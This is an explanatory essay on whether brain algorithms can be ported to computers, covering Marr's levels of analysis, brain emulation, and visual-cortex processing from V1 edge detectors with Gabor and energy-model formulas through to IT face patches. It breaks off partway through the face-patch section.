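# Porting the brain's algorithms to computers: what is known of the visual cortex and whether other mental functions could follow

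## What it means to port an algorithm from the brain

Porting an algorithm from the brain means finding the steps by which a brain circuit turns inputs into outputs, then writing those steps as a program that does the same job on a computer. The usual example is the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles signals from the eyes. It recognises things in stages, from edges to shapes to faces, and neuroscientists understand it better than most other parts of the brain. Some researchers argue that neuroscience could find the algorithms behind other mental functions in the same way, and that computers would then run them far faster than brain cells can. Others would rather copy a brain, cell by cell, without waiting to understand it. A third group argues that training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data leads to the same abilities, so AI has little need for the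 brain's methods.

### Neurons, the cortex and the path of a visual signal

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons. When those signals push its voltage past a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre to other cells. One spike from a given neuron looks much like the next, so in most accounts the number of spikes per second, the firing rate, carries the information, though researchers have long debated how much the exact timing of spikes adds. The fibre ends at synapses, junctions where the spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Most neuroscientists think that learning and memory consist largely of these changes.

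The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains, using the same counting method, gives 61 to 73 billion. About 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), though the averages in the three studies it uses for this count range from 10 to 21 billion. The cortex is a folded sheet a few millimetres thick that covers most of the brain. Its areas do different jobs, including vision, hearing and controlling movement, but their wiring looks surprisingly similar under a microscope.

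A visual signal starts in the retina at the back of the eye and passes through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1. From there neuroscientists distinguish two routes. The dorsal stream processes motion quickly. The ventral stream, which is used to recognize objects, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes V1 neurons as responding to edges at particular angles, many V4 neurons to curved pieces of an object's outline, and later areas to whole shapes and faces.

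Each neuron has a receptive field, the part of the visual scene in which a pattern can change its firing. These fields grow from about one degree of visual angle or less in V1 (a little finger at arm's length covers roughly one degree) to several degrees in IT. Along the way, cells also increasingly combine selectivity, which means responding to one pattern and not to others, with tolerance, which means continuing to respond when that pattern moves or changes size. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex for Core Visual Object Recognition* (Cadieu et al., 2014) describes IT responses as selective for an object's identity and tolerant of its position, scale, pose and background. The two properties conflict, because a cell that fires for anything cannot distinguish between objects, and a cell that fires only for one exact arrangement of light stops responding when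 the object moves.

The brain recognizes objects quickly. Serre and Poggio, citing earlier recordings from monkeys, report in *A Neuromorphic Approach to Computer Vision* (2010) that about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, the activity of a small group of IT neurons already carries enough information to identify the object's category. This speed limits what the algorithm could be. A neuron needs milliseconds for each step, so a recognition task that takes a few hundred milliseconds leaves room for at most hundreds of steps in a row, as the neuroscientist Richard Granger points out in *How Brains Are Built* (2017). An ordinary program may take billions of steps. To finish in so few, the brain must have a great many neurons working at once.

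### What, how and in what material

The standard vocabulary for this subject comes from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which treats seeing as information processing. Marr thought that we fully understand such a process only if we can explain it at three levels, and he illustrated this with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill:

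- buying nothing costs nothing
- the order of the goods makes no difference
- paying for two piles separately comes to the same total
- returning an item cancels its price.

Those conditions define addition and no other operation, whatever the numerals and whatever the machine.

The next level down, representation and algorithm, covers how the device writes its numbers and what steps it takes from input to output. To add 37 and 25, a child with a pencil adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 62. A computer chip typically holds the same numbers in binary, as 100101 and 011001, and gets 111110, which is 62. The chip uses different numerals but recognisably the same procedure, working from right to left and carrying whenever a column overflows. Someone who counts out 37 pebbles, then 25 more, and then counts the whole pile computes the same sum by a different algorithm.

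The bottom level is the material, which here means either pencil and paper or wires and transistors. (A working paper of 1976, Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, because it separated mechanisms such as adders and memories from the components that they consist of.)

Porting is conceivable because of Marr's claim that the levels depend on one another only loosely. If the same carrying procedure can run in a child's head and on a chip, then perhaps the procedure that runs in V1 can run on a chip too. But the levels are not independent. Marr's example in 1976 was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with digital memory and adders would use a different algorithm for it from an engineer with a laser and photographic plates. Brains and chips also differ in their hardware. Brains can form connections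 easily because fibres grow one by one in three dimensions, and a brain has something like ten thousand times as many connections as cells. In the computers of Marr's day, the number of connections was comparable to the number of switching elements. A method that suits a brain may be awkward on a computer. Some thought this an insurmountable obstacle, but Marr replied that a programmer can always rewrite a parallel procedure as a serial one. A computer could therefore do the job, but how long it would take remains open.

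Finding the algorithm is a separate difficulty. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. A working program also doesn't prove much about the brain. In 1976 Marr and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for judging depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed a second algorithm that fitted the evidence better, without changing their theory of what the brain had to compute.

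### Copying cells, copying steps, borrowing ideas

Marr's levels separate three projects that people often run together.

Whole brain emulation starts from the bottom level. It aims to simulate a particular brain from a scan of its cells and connections, in enough detail to reproduce its algorithms whether or not anyone understands them. Algorithm-level emulation keeps the top two levels and drops the third. It reproduces in code the steps by which a circuit turns inputs into outputs, without copying the circuit's cells. Loose inspiration means taking an idea from the brain and changing the rest at will. For example, the convolutional network is an artificial neural network that applies the same small learned filters across a whole image, layer after layer. It was partly inspired by early findings about V1, but the engineers who build one want it to label pictures correctly and need not care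 whether V1 works that way.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, draw the line between emulating and merely simulating in mathematical terms. Suppose a system has an internal state x, receives inputs I and produces outputs O, according to two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The first rule gives the next state, and the second gives the output. A model with its own rules F and G simulates the system if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if its states can also be paired one to one with the system's so that F is the same as f. By this test, the pebble counter only simulates the child with the pencil, while a program that carries digits emulates the child's procedure. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this test too strict for brains,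 because noise and chaos would soon make even a perfect copy diverge from the original. They accept a model that stays within the range of what the original might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The paper reserves the word "emulation" for models with an accurate wiring diagram, changeable synapses and a good deal of detail inside each neuron, so a ported algorithm would not qualify. The phrase "algorithm-level emulation" uses the word in the equations' more general sense, with x standing for the quantities the algorithm handles instead of voltages in cells.

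Sandberg and Bostrom also give a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Like Marr's, it runs from abstract to physical, but it divides the physical end much more finely. The last column shows where the projects fall on this scale.

| Level | What the model represents | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI | Emulating algorithms |
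| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them | Emulating algorithms |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity | Emulating algorithms |
| 4 | Networks of neurons that fire spikes | Emulating cells |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each neuron | Emulating cells |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | Emulating cells |
| 7 | Proteins and the activity of genes | Emulating cells, if such detail matters |
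| 8–9 | Protein complexes, their states and their places in the cell | Emulating cells, if such detail matters |
| 10 | Single molecules and their random behaviour | Emulating cells, if such detail matters |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Emulating cells, if such detail matters |

The table has no row for algorithms only loosely inspired by the brain, such as artificial neural networks. These resemble level 3 models, since their units behave rather like average firing rates, but the units don't have to correspond to any population of real neurons.

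In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected whole brain emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about less detailed models, and two suspected that early attempts might need the finer detail of level 8 or 9. Models closer to level 11 require steeply increasing computing power, while those closer to level 1 require less computing power but far more understanding. The more detailed levels appeal to Sandberg and Bostrom because a modeller needs only a database of parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They concede that some grasp of function is still necessary, if only to know which data to collect.

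V1 could be emulated or ported. One milestone in the roadmap is emulating a V1 circuit from a scan of one particular brain. Porting V1 would not require such a scan, but it would require a description of what V1 does.

Both projects also assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some size, a system's behaviour no longer depends on exactly what its smaller parts are doing. This is true of a laser but not of a turbulent fluid. Copying cells can succeed if the cut-off is at any level a computer can simulate, perhaps the synapse. Algorithm-level emulation needs a higher cut-off, at groups of neurons or above, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought was possible but perhaps less likely.

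### The argument in five premises

Granger hopes that algorithm-level emulation can do for the parts of the brain that learn and think what artificial devices have done for other organs. An artificial kidney contains no kidney cells, yet it performs equivalent operations well enough to keep a patient alive. Cochlear implants, which followed from an analysis of how the inner ear works, have given hearing to more than 100,000 people. Serre and Poggio suggest that the visual cortex may serve as a "proxy for the rest of the cortex" and that working out its computations would open the way to language and planning.

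Put together and spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Neuroscientists largely understand the algorithm of the visual cortex.
2. Other mental functions have algorithms of a comparable kind.
3. Researchers can identify those algorithms.
4. Code can do the same job as the circuits that run them now.
5. Computers would run that code much faster than neurons run the original.

The argument's conclusion is that programs could come to perform the brain's other functions, and much faster. This conclusion depends only on premises 2 to 5. Vision is the evidence for premises 2 and 3, because it is the case where porting an algorithm from the brain has supposedly worked once.

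The dispute over whether anyone understands vision or can only predict it is about premise 1. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) described recognition as a rapid and largely one-way cascade that ends in IT, but wrote that its algorithm "remains little-understood". The picture of successive stages is also disputed. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex supports a non-hierarchical view of human visual recognition* (2026) describes the arrangement beyond the earliest areas as largely unknown and disputed. Gardner and colleagues consider how the brain keeps track of which features belong to which object an unsolved problem.

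Whether the cortex runs one algorithm or many matters to premise 2, and to how much work premise 3 would involve. If the areas that plan and remember run the same procedure as the visual areas, then knowledge of vision already explains part of how they work. If not, researchers have to start again for each function. Premise 3 depends on what they have found outside the visual system so far, and Granger, though a supporter, grants that there is no comparable understanding of advanced cognition. Advocates of copying cells diverge from the argument at this premise, because their project is meant to succeed even if nobody ever identifies the algorithms.

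Sandberg and Bostrom do not dispute premise 4 in principle. They start from the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a general-purpose computer can compute anything that a physical system computes, but they note that this does not make the computation practical. Premise 5 concerns how large the gain in speed would be, which depends on more than the gap between the firing rates of neurons and the clock rates of chips.

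Someone who favors training networks instead could accept all five premises and still question the value of the conclusion. If trained systems already do the job, a ported algorithm is worth the effort only where it does something they cannot or does the same thing with fewer resources.

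## How the visual cortex builds shapes from edges

DiCarlo and colleagues judged in 2012 that researchers understood processing in the primary visual cortex (V1) reasonably well but in the later areas V4 and IT poorly. The standard account of V1 goes back to recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began making in cats in the 1950s. Much of what researchers believe about the later areas extends that account by analogy, and the experimental support gets weaker towards IT.

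### The route and its timing

The retina's output cells respond best to small spots. Stephen Kuffler discovered that their receptive fields consist of concentric "on" and "off" zones, as *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* recounts. In one kind of cell, light on a small central disc speeds up firing and light on the surrounding ring slows it down. In the other kind, light has the opposite effects. Because the disc and the ring oppose each other, firing depends more on the contrast between neighbouring points than on overall brightness. Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between retina and cortex, have the same kind of field. In cats, at least, Hubel and Wiesel found no cells before the cortex that responded better to a line at one angle than at another.

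In macaque monkeys, the LGN typically first responds about 40 milliseconds after a picture appears, and each later area responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before, according to DiCarlo's 2015 lecture slides, *Neural mechanisms underlying visual object recognition*. In the table below, the receptive field widths for V1, V4 and IT come from *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*. The width for V2 is an estimate based on the rule of thumb in *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization* that fields grow about 2.5 times at each stage.

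| Stage | What cells typically respond to | Width of receptive field | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGN | Small spots lighter or darker than their surroundings | Well under 1° near the centre of gaze | 40 ms |
| V1 | Edges and bars at one angle | 0.5–2° near the centre of gaze | 50 ms |
| V2 | Combinations of edges, including natural textures | Perhaps 1–5° | 60 ms |
| V4 | Curved pieces of an outline | 2–10° | 70 ms |
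| IT | Complex shapes, objects and faces | 10–30° | 80–100 ms |

A cell firing at 100 spikes per second, which is fast for the cortex, sends only one spike in ten milliseconds. The first signals must therefore leave each area before most of its cells have fired more than once or twice.

The order seems to be the same in people. *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* estimated the timing from brain scans that track blood flow. Responses peaked after about 50 to 110 milliseconds in V1, 70 to 170 in the human counterpart of V4, and 80 to 200 in a later area of the ventral stream. These ranges overlap a good deal, and V1 is still active when the later areas have started, so signals have time to travel back to it.

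### Hubel and Wiesel's recordings

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from V1, also called the striate cortex, in 24 cats. They anaesthetised each cat lightly, gave it a muscle relaxant to keep its eyes still, and ventilated it artificially. They lowered a sharpened tungsten wire into the cortex until it picked up the spikes of a single cell. They shone spots of light on the retina or on a screen, and marked on paper where the light raised or suppressed the cell's firing. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

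At first the cells hardly responded to spots. *The life of the cortical column* describes how, in 1958, after several hours on one cell, Hubel and Wiesel slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector and "the cell went off like a machine gun", as Hubel later put it. The cell was responding to the faint moving line that the edge of the slide cast across the retina, not to the dot.

In their 1959 paper, Hubel and Wiesel described a cell that fired strongly when a slit of light 1° wide and 8° long was vertical in its receptive field, but did not respond when the slit was horizontal. A round spot covering the whole field also had no effect. The cell fired each time they swept the vertical slit from side to side across the field, but stayed silent when they moved the horizontal slit up and down. The map of the field explained these responses, because light excited the cell in a narrow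 vertical strip and inhibited it on both sides. A vertical slit filled the strip and missed the sides, whereas a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the sides, so excitation and inhibition cancelled out.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, extended the work to 303 cells in 40 cats and classed 233 as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight boundaries between them. Light adds up within a region, the two kinds of region oppose each other, and a map made with small spots roughly predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. Such maps were useless for complex cells. A complex cell also needs an edge or bar at a particular angle, and a tilt of more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply, but the exact position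 matters far less. One complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16° long. The count of simple cells may be too high, because Hubel and Wiesel tested half of them mainly with moving stimuli and suspected that some would prove complex on further study.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme with two steps. In the first, several LGN cells whose "on" centres lie in a row across the retina all excite one V1 cell, called a simple cell. A bar of light along the row excites all of the LGN cells, while a bar across it excites only one or two, so the simple cell responds to bars at the angle of the row. In the second step, several simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different positions all excite a complex cell. A bar at that angle anywhere in this range of positions activates at least one of the simple cells, which is enough to drive the complex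 cell.

The arrangement of the cortex made this scheme more plausible. An electrode moving straight down from the surface met cell after cell that responded to the same angle, so the cells the scheme connects are neighbours. But Hubel and Wiesel had no direct evidence of the connections. Getting it would have required recording from a cortical cell and, one by one, all the cells that feed into it, which they considered hopeless with the techniques of the time. They called their diagrams tentative and warned against taking them literally.

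Monkeys have the same types of cell, but in different proportions. In *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) recorded 272 cells in macaques, of which 177 were complex and only 25 (9%) were simple, compared with 77% simple in the cats. They thought the true share of simple cells was higher, because these cells are small and hard to isolate, and because some electrodes stopped short of the layers where they are most common. Another 53 cells, called "hypercomplex", responded to a short line but much less, or not at all, to a longer one, so they are sensitive to the ends of lines. By then, Hubel and Wiesel were saying that their idea that each type feeds the next might be over-simplified.

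### Formulas for simple and complex cells

Researchers have since turned the two types into equations. The usual model of a simple cell is the Gabor filter, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor. It is a patch of stripes that fades out towards the edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The symbols have the following meanings:

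- x and y give a position in the image, measured from the centre of the receptive field
- θ is the direction at right angles to the stripes, and x′ and y′ are distances across and along them
- σ sets how quickly the filter fades out
- γ sets its proportions, with values below 1 making it longer in the direction of the stripes
- λ is the width of one full cycle, a light stripe plus a dark one
- φ, the phase, shifts the stripes sideways within the patch. At φ = 0 there is an excitatory strip in the middle with inhibitory flanks. A quarter-cycle shift puts excitation on one side of the centre and inhibition on the other, which suits an edge.

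To get the cell's response L, multiply the brightness of the image at each point, I(x, y), by the filter's value there, and add up the results:

L = Σ g(x, y) × I(x, y)

Where L is negative, the model cell does not fire, since a neuron cannot produce fewer than zero spikes. Other functions fit the receptive fields too. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* analyses Gabor filters alongside derivatives of a bell curve, which have a similar striped shape.

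For a complex cell, the standard formula is the energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen introduced in 1985 to explain how people see motion. It takes two Gabor filters that are the same except for a quarter-cycle difference in phase, squares their responses, L₁ and L₂, and adds them:

E = L₁² + L₂²

Adding the squares removes the effect of position. If the image consists of stripes that match the filters, then L₁ = A cos ψ and L₂ = A sin ψ, where A depends on the stripes' contrast and ψ on their position. Since cos²ψ + sin²ψ = 1, L₁² + L₂² = A² wherever the stripes lie. Two simple cells with opposite filters together cover the positive and negative values of each L, so a complex cell could get E from four simple cells whose firing grows as the square of their input.

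### An edge that moves by one pixel

A row of eight pixels is enough to show the difference. The two filters are rough Gabor filters with rounded values, offset from each other by about a quarter of a cycle.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 4 | −4 | −7 | −3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | −4 |
| Filter 2 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −7 | −7 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

Dark pixels have brightness 0 and bright pixels have brightness 1, with the bright side on the right. If the edge falls between pixels 4 and 5, pixels 5 to 8 are bright. Filter 1 gives 3 + 7 + 4 − 4 = 10, and filter 2 gives −7 − 1 + 4 + 4 = 0. Shifting the edge changes the results as follows.

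| Edge between pixels | L₁ | L₂ | E = L₁² + L₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | −7 | 98 |
| 4 and 5 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 and 6 | 7 | 7 | 98 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 | 8 | 64 |

When the edge moves one pixel to the right from the centre, the first simple cell's response drops by 30% and the second's rises from 0 to 7, while the complex cell's response falls by only 2%. When the edge moves two pixels, the first simple cell stops responding and the complex cell's response falls by about a third. The complex cell tolerates small shifts, but its response weakens as the edge nears the end of the filters.

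Hubel and Wiesel's wiring can produce a complex cell that distinguishes an edge from its mirror image, but the energy model cannot. If the bright side is on the left instead, L₁ becomes −10 and E is still 100. Some real complex cells cannot tell the two apart either, but in 1962 Hubel and Wiesel described one that a vertical edge excited when the light was on the left and inhibited when the light was on the right. Their scheme produces this behavior if all the simple cells feeding the complex cell have their bright sides on the left. In monkeys they found both kinds of complex cell and presumed that the two had quite different connections to simple cells, so using one formula for all complex cells is a simplification.

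Both models also have a problem with contrast. Doubling the brightness difference at the edge doubles L and quadruples E, whereas the firing of real cells levels off. In 1992 David Heeger proposed that each cell's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours, an operation called divisive normalisation:

Rᵢ = k × Eᵢ / (s² + Σⱼ Eⱼ)

Here Rᵢ is the firing rate of cell i and Eᵢ is its energy from the previous formula. The sum runs over all cells j in the neighbourhood, including cell i itself and cells that respond to other angles. The constant k sets the highest possible rate, and s sets how much contrast it takes before the response levels off. Suppose k is 100 spikes per second, s² is 20, our complex cell has E = 100, and the energies in its neighbourhood add up to 180. The cell then fires at 100 × 100 / (20 + 180) = 50 spikes per second. At twice the contrast, its energy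 is 400 and the total is 720, so it fires at 40,000 / 740, or about 54. The rate has hardly changed, and the ratios between the cells' rates remain the same. The pattern of activity therefore depends more on the shape of the edge than on the lighting. The formula also explains why adding a second set of stripes at right angles weakens a cell's response to the first. The extra stripes increase the total on the bottom of the fraction but add almost nothing to the top.

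Researchers often sort real cells by their responses to drifting stripes. A simple cell's response rises and falls as each stripe passes, while a complex cell's stays fairly level. *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* divides the size of this fluctuation by the average firing rate, and counts ratios above 1 as simple and below 1 as complex. Of 37 cells in area 18, which borders V1, 20 were simple and 17 complex. Most of the ratios fell between 1.6 and 2.0 or between 0.2 and 0.6, which suggests two distinct types. However, Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach argued in 2002 that this ratio can produce two clusters even if the underlying cells form a continuum, because neurons have a firing threshold. If the cells do form a continuum, the formulas could still hold, since a single circuit might produce anything between the two extremes, but the idea of two successive steps would be less convincing.

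### Curves, textures and parts of objects

Complex cells slightly puzzled Hubel and Wiesel in 1962. Each earlier stage had been more selective than the one before, but complex cells were less selective about exact position than the simple cells thought to feed them. Hubel and Wiesel saw a possible use for this. A brain with separate cells for every form at every retinal position and size would need thousands of cells per form. It would need far fewer if it discarded exact position early and then combined what remained.

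A cell could detect a bend in an outline by combining input from two complex cells, one responding to horizontal edges and the other to 45-degree edges just to the right. If neither input is strong enough to make the cell fire alone, it responds only to the bend. Because both inputs tolerate small shifts, the cell still responds when the bend shifts a little. Another cell could pool several cells that detect the same bend at neighbouring positions, and so respond to that bend over a wider area. Repeating the combining and pooling would give cells that respond to longer pieces of outline, then to parts of objects. *A Neuromorphic Approach to Computer Vision* describes a program that works this way, with layers that match patterns and layers that pool over position and size. The program belongs to a family that includes the neocognitron and HMAX.

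Matching and pooling have to alternate. A cell that pooled every edge in a large field at once would respond equally to a T and an L, because it would detect a horizontal line and a vertical one but not how they were arranged. Pooling over short distances, matching, and pooling again keeps roughly the right arrangement at each scale.

DiCarlo and colleagues describe the overall effect geometrically. They treat each neuron in an area as one axis of a space, so the area's response to an image is a point in that space. As an object moves, turns or changes size, the point traces out a surface. In the retina and V1, the surfaces for different objects are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. By IT they are flatter and further apart, so a single flat boundary can separate cars, for example, from everything else. A neuron could implement that boundary by taking a weighted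 sum of its inputs and applying a threshold. The ventral stream rearranges the retina's information about the object into a form that is easy to read, but adds no new information about it.

Experiments on the middle stages are consistent with this account, though they don't reveal the wiring. In 2013 Jeremy Freeman, Corey Ziemba and colleagues compared V1 and V2, in a study that DiCarlo reproduces. They made two kinds of artificial image from each of 15 photographs of textures. The first kept the photograph's overall mix of orientations and stripe widths and looked like noise. The second also kept the correlations between the outputs of V1-like filters at different positions, angles and scales, and people could readily recognise natural structure in it. The team recorded from 102 cells in V1 and 103 in V2 of 13 anaesthetised macaques while showing the images in 9,000 presentations of 100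 milliseconds each.

V1 cells responded about equally to both sorts, but V2 cells often fired more for the naturalistic textures. The difference was statistically significant in 63% of V2 cells and 15% of V1 cells, and it appeared in V2 soon after the response began. A cell can be sensitive to correlations between filters only if it combines the outputs of several of them, so V2 seems to combine V1's signals in a way that V1 does not. But the most effective textures varied from cell to cell, and no one has found a simple description, like "an edge at 30 degrees", of what V2 cells respond to.

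The best-known evidence on V4 comes from Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor's *Shape representation in area V4* (2001). They built 366 shapes from convex and concave pieces of outline and recorded how 109 V4 cells in macaques responded. Many cells responded to a particular curvature at a particular place on the shape, such as a sharp point at the lower left, and much less to the rest of the outline. The place is relative to the shape itself, which Gardner and colleagues call an object-centred frame. Together, such cells can represent a whole outline as a list of parts, each with its curvature and place.

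Most IT cells are hard to describe simply, though the face patches are a partial exception. One cell that DiCarlo and colleagues describe responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 pictures of objects, and they saw no obvious feature that set those pictures apart. Receptive fields also vary widely in size, with averages of 10°, 16.5° and 24.5° in three studies. There is still a trade-off between selectivity and tolerance, because the most selective IT cells tolerate changes in position and size least. The solution appears only in the population, where a simple weighted sum of the activity of a few hundred IT cells identifies objects almost perfectly when they shift by up to 3°, or shrink or grow by a factor of three.

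### What the one-way picture leaves out

The wiring of the visual cortex suggests that signals travel backwards as well as forwards. Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, collected published findings on the macaque's visual system and counted 305 connections between 32 areas. That is 31% of the number possible if every area were linked to every other, and they suspected the true figure was nearer 40%. The great majority of the connections run in both directions.

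Felleman and Van Essen arranged the areas in a hierarchy according to the cortical layers where the fibres between them begin and end. Fibres running forwards typically begin in the upper layers of one area and end in the fourth of six layers in the next. Fibres running backwards often begin in the lower layers and end outside the fourth. By this rule, the visual areas form ten levels. About 10% of the relationships did not fit cleanly, and the two researchers could not tell whether these were true exceptions or errors in the data. Claus Hilgetag and colleagues later searched the same data by computer. They confirmed that the areas were strongly hierarchical but found about 150,000 orderings that fitted equally well. The sequence from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT is therefore a reasonable summary of one route, but it does not show all the connections.

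Another route, the dorsal stream, runs towards the parietal lobe, at the top and back of the brain, and helps guide the eyes and shape the hand around an object. Its cells also carry some information about shape, though IT is much better at distinguishing objects. Felleman and Van Essen found the streams partly separate and partly mixed, with cross-connections at successive stages. The division begins to show in V1. Many complex cells there keep firing as a line moves across their receptive fields, and about half of those in macaques respond much more strongly to movement in one direction than in the opposite one. A program that copied only the ventral stream would recognise a cup but would lack much of what the brain uses to pick it up.

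Hubel and Wiesel's diagrams also leave out connections within an area, showing each cell adding up input from the stage below. Normalisation requires some way for the activity of neighbouring cells to reduce a cell's response, and the formula doesn't specify how. Fibres between neighbours could do it, but so could changes in the input from earlier stages or feedback from later ones. Because several circuits could carry out the same calculation, a programmer can port it without knowing which of them V1 uses, but researchers can't work out from the formula alone how V1 does it.

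Feedback is harder to leave out, and researchers disagree about how much it contributes. In one view, each area of the ventral stream processes its input and passes the result on to the next, with no need for feedback. The main argument for this view is speed. People can report whether a scene contains an animal within about 250 milliseconds, and according to *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* their eyes can start to move towards the right picture after 100 to 120 milliseconds. The first signals reach the far end of IT in a monkey at roughly that time, which leaves little time for feedback. The one-way program in *A Neuromorphic Approach to Computer Vision* also did about as well as people at spotting animals in briefly shown pictures. Both were right about 90% of the time when there was little clutter, and both did worse as clutter increased.

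On the other view, later areas send back an estimate of the whole scene, which helps earlier areas interpret a faint or partly hidden edge. The texture experiment offers weak evidence for this. V1 cells at first responded equally to textures and noise, then slightly more to textures, perhaps because of signals from V2 or beyond. But slow circuits within V1 might also explain the delay.

Stronger evidence comes from pictures that are hard to recognise. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior* (2019), Kohitij Kar, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues found hundreds of pictures that monkeys and people recognised well but one-way artificial networks did not. In macaques, enough information to identify the object appeared in IT about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for easier ones. In *Fast recurrent processing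 via ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* (2021), Kar and DiCarlo used a drug to silence part of the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that exchanges signals with IT. IT activity more than 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared became less informative, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the pictures that took longest to resolve.

This second experiment intervenes in the circuit instead of only timing it, so it is good evidence that feedback contributes to recognition even when a picture appears briefly. The largely one-way cascade described in DiCarlo's 2012 review still fits easy pictures, which IT can identify from the first wave of activity. To reproduce the brain's steps for harder pictures, an algorithm would need loops, including at least one that passes outside the visual cortex.

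## Neurons that respond to faces and to particular people

A face patch is a small region of the inferotemporal cortex (IT) in which most cells respond more to faces than to other things. In several of these patches, a short formula predicts the cells' responses to new faces fairly well. The formula contradicts the popular belief that the visual cortex has one neuron for every face we know.

### From scattered cells to patches

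In papers of 1969 and 1972, Charles Gross and colleagues at MIT reported IT cells that fired selectively to hands and faces. In *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002), Gross gives some credit to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in 1967 had predicted single neurons for faces, hands and other meaningful things, grouped in their own regions of cortex. Konorski's prediction extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy beyond the early visual areas and also drew on patients who could no longer recognise faces after brain damage. Edmund Rolls also claims to have discovered face cells, and the website of his Oxford Centre for Computational Neuroscience dates the discovery to papers of 1979.

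*Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque* (Desimone, Albright and colleagues, 1984) was the first systematic survey of IT with both simple stimuli, such as edges and bars, and complex ones, such as models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. Face cells were most common deep in the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. But early studies found that even in the richest spots at most 20 to 30% of cells were selective for faces, and an experimenter with a single electrode could spend days looking for them.

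Brain imaging showed researchers where to look for neurons that respond to faces. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher reported that functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, picked out a face-selective area in what seemed to be the same place in every person scanned (Tsao 2014, *The Macaque Face Patch System*). But MRI measures at the scale of one cubic millimetre, which contains a great many neurons, and neighbouring neurons can behave quite differently. Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald, Margaret Livingstone and Roger Tootell therefore scanned macaques, located the face-selective regions, and lowered electrodes into the largest. Macaques have six of these face patches along each temporal lobe, in similar places from one animal to the next.

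In the 2006 recordings, the team tested every cell they came across with 96 pictures, 16 of them faces. Of the cells that responded to any picture, 97% were face-selective, meaning that their average responses to faces and to other objects differed by at least a factor of two. Faces excited about 90% of the responsive cells and suppressed 7%. A few round objects, such as a clock and an apple, also produced small responses, so the cells were probably reacting to shape.

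The percentage depends on the criterion. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) used d′, which compares the gap between the average responses with how much the responses vary. Only 54.5% of 310 visually responsive cells in a middle patch passed their threshold.

The six patches form a network. When Tsao's group passed a weak current through one patch while the monkey was in the scanner, the other patches became active but the cortex around them did not.

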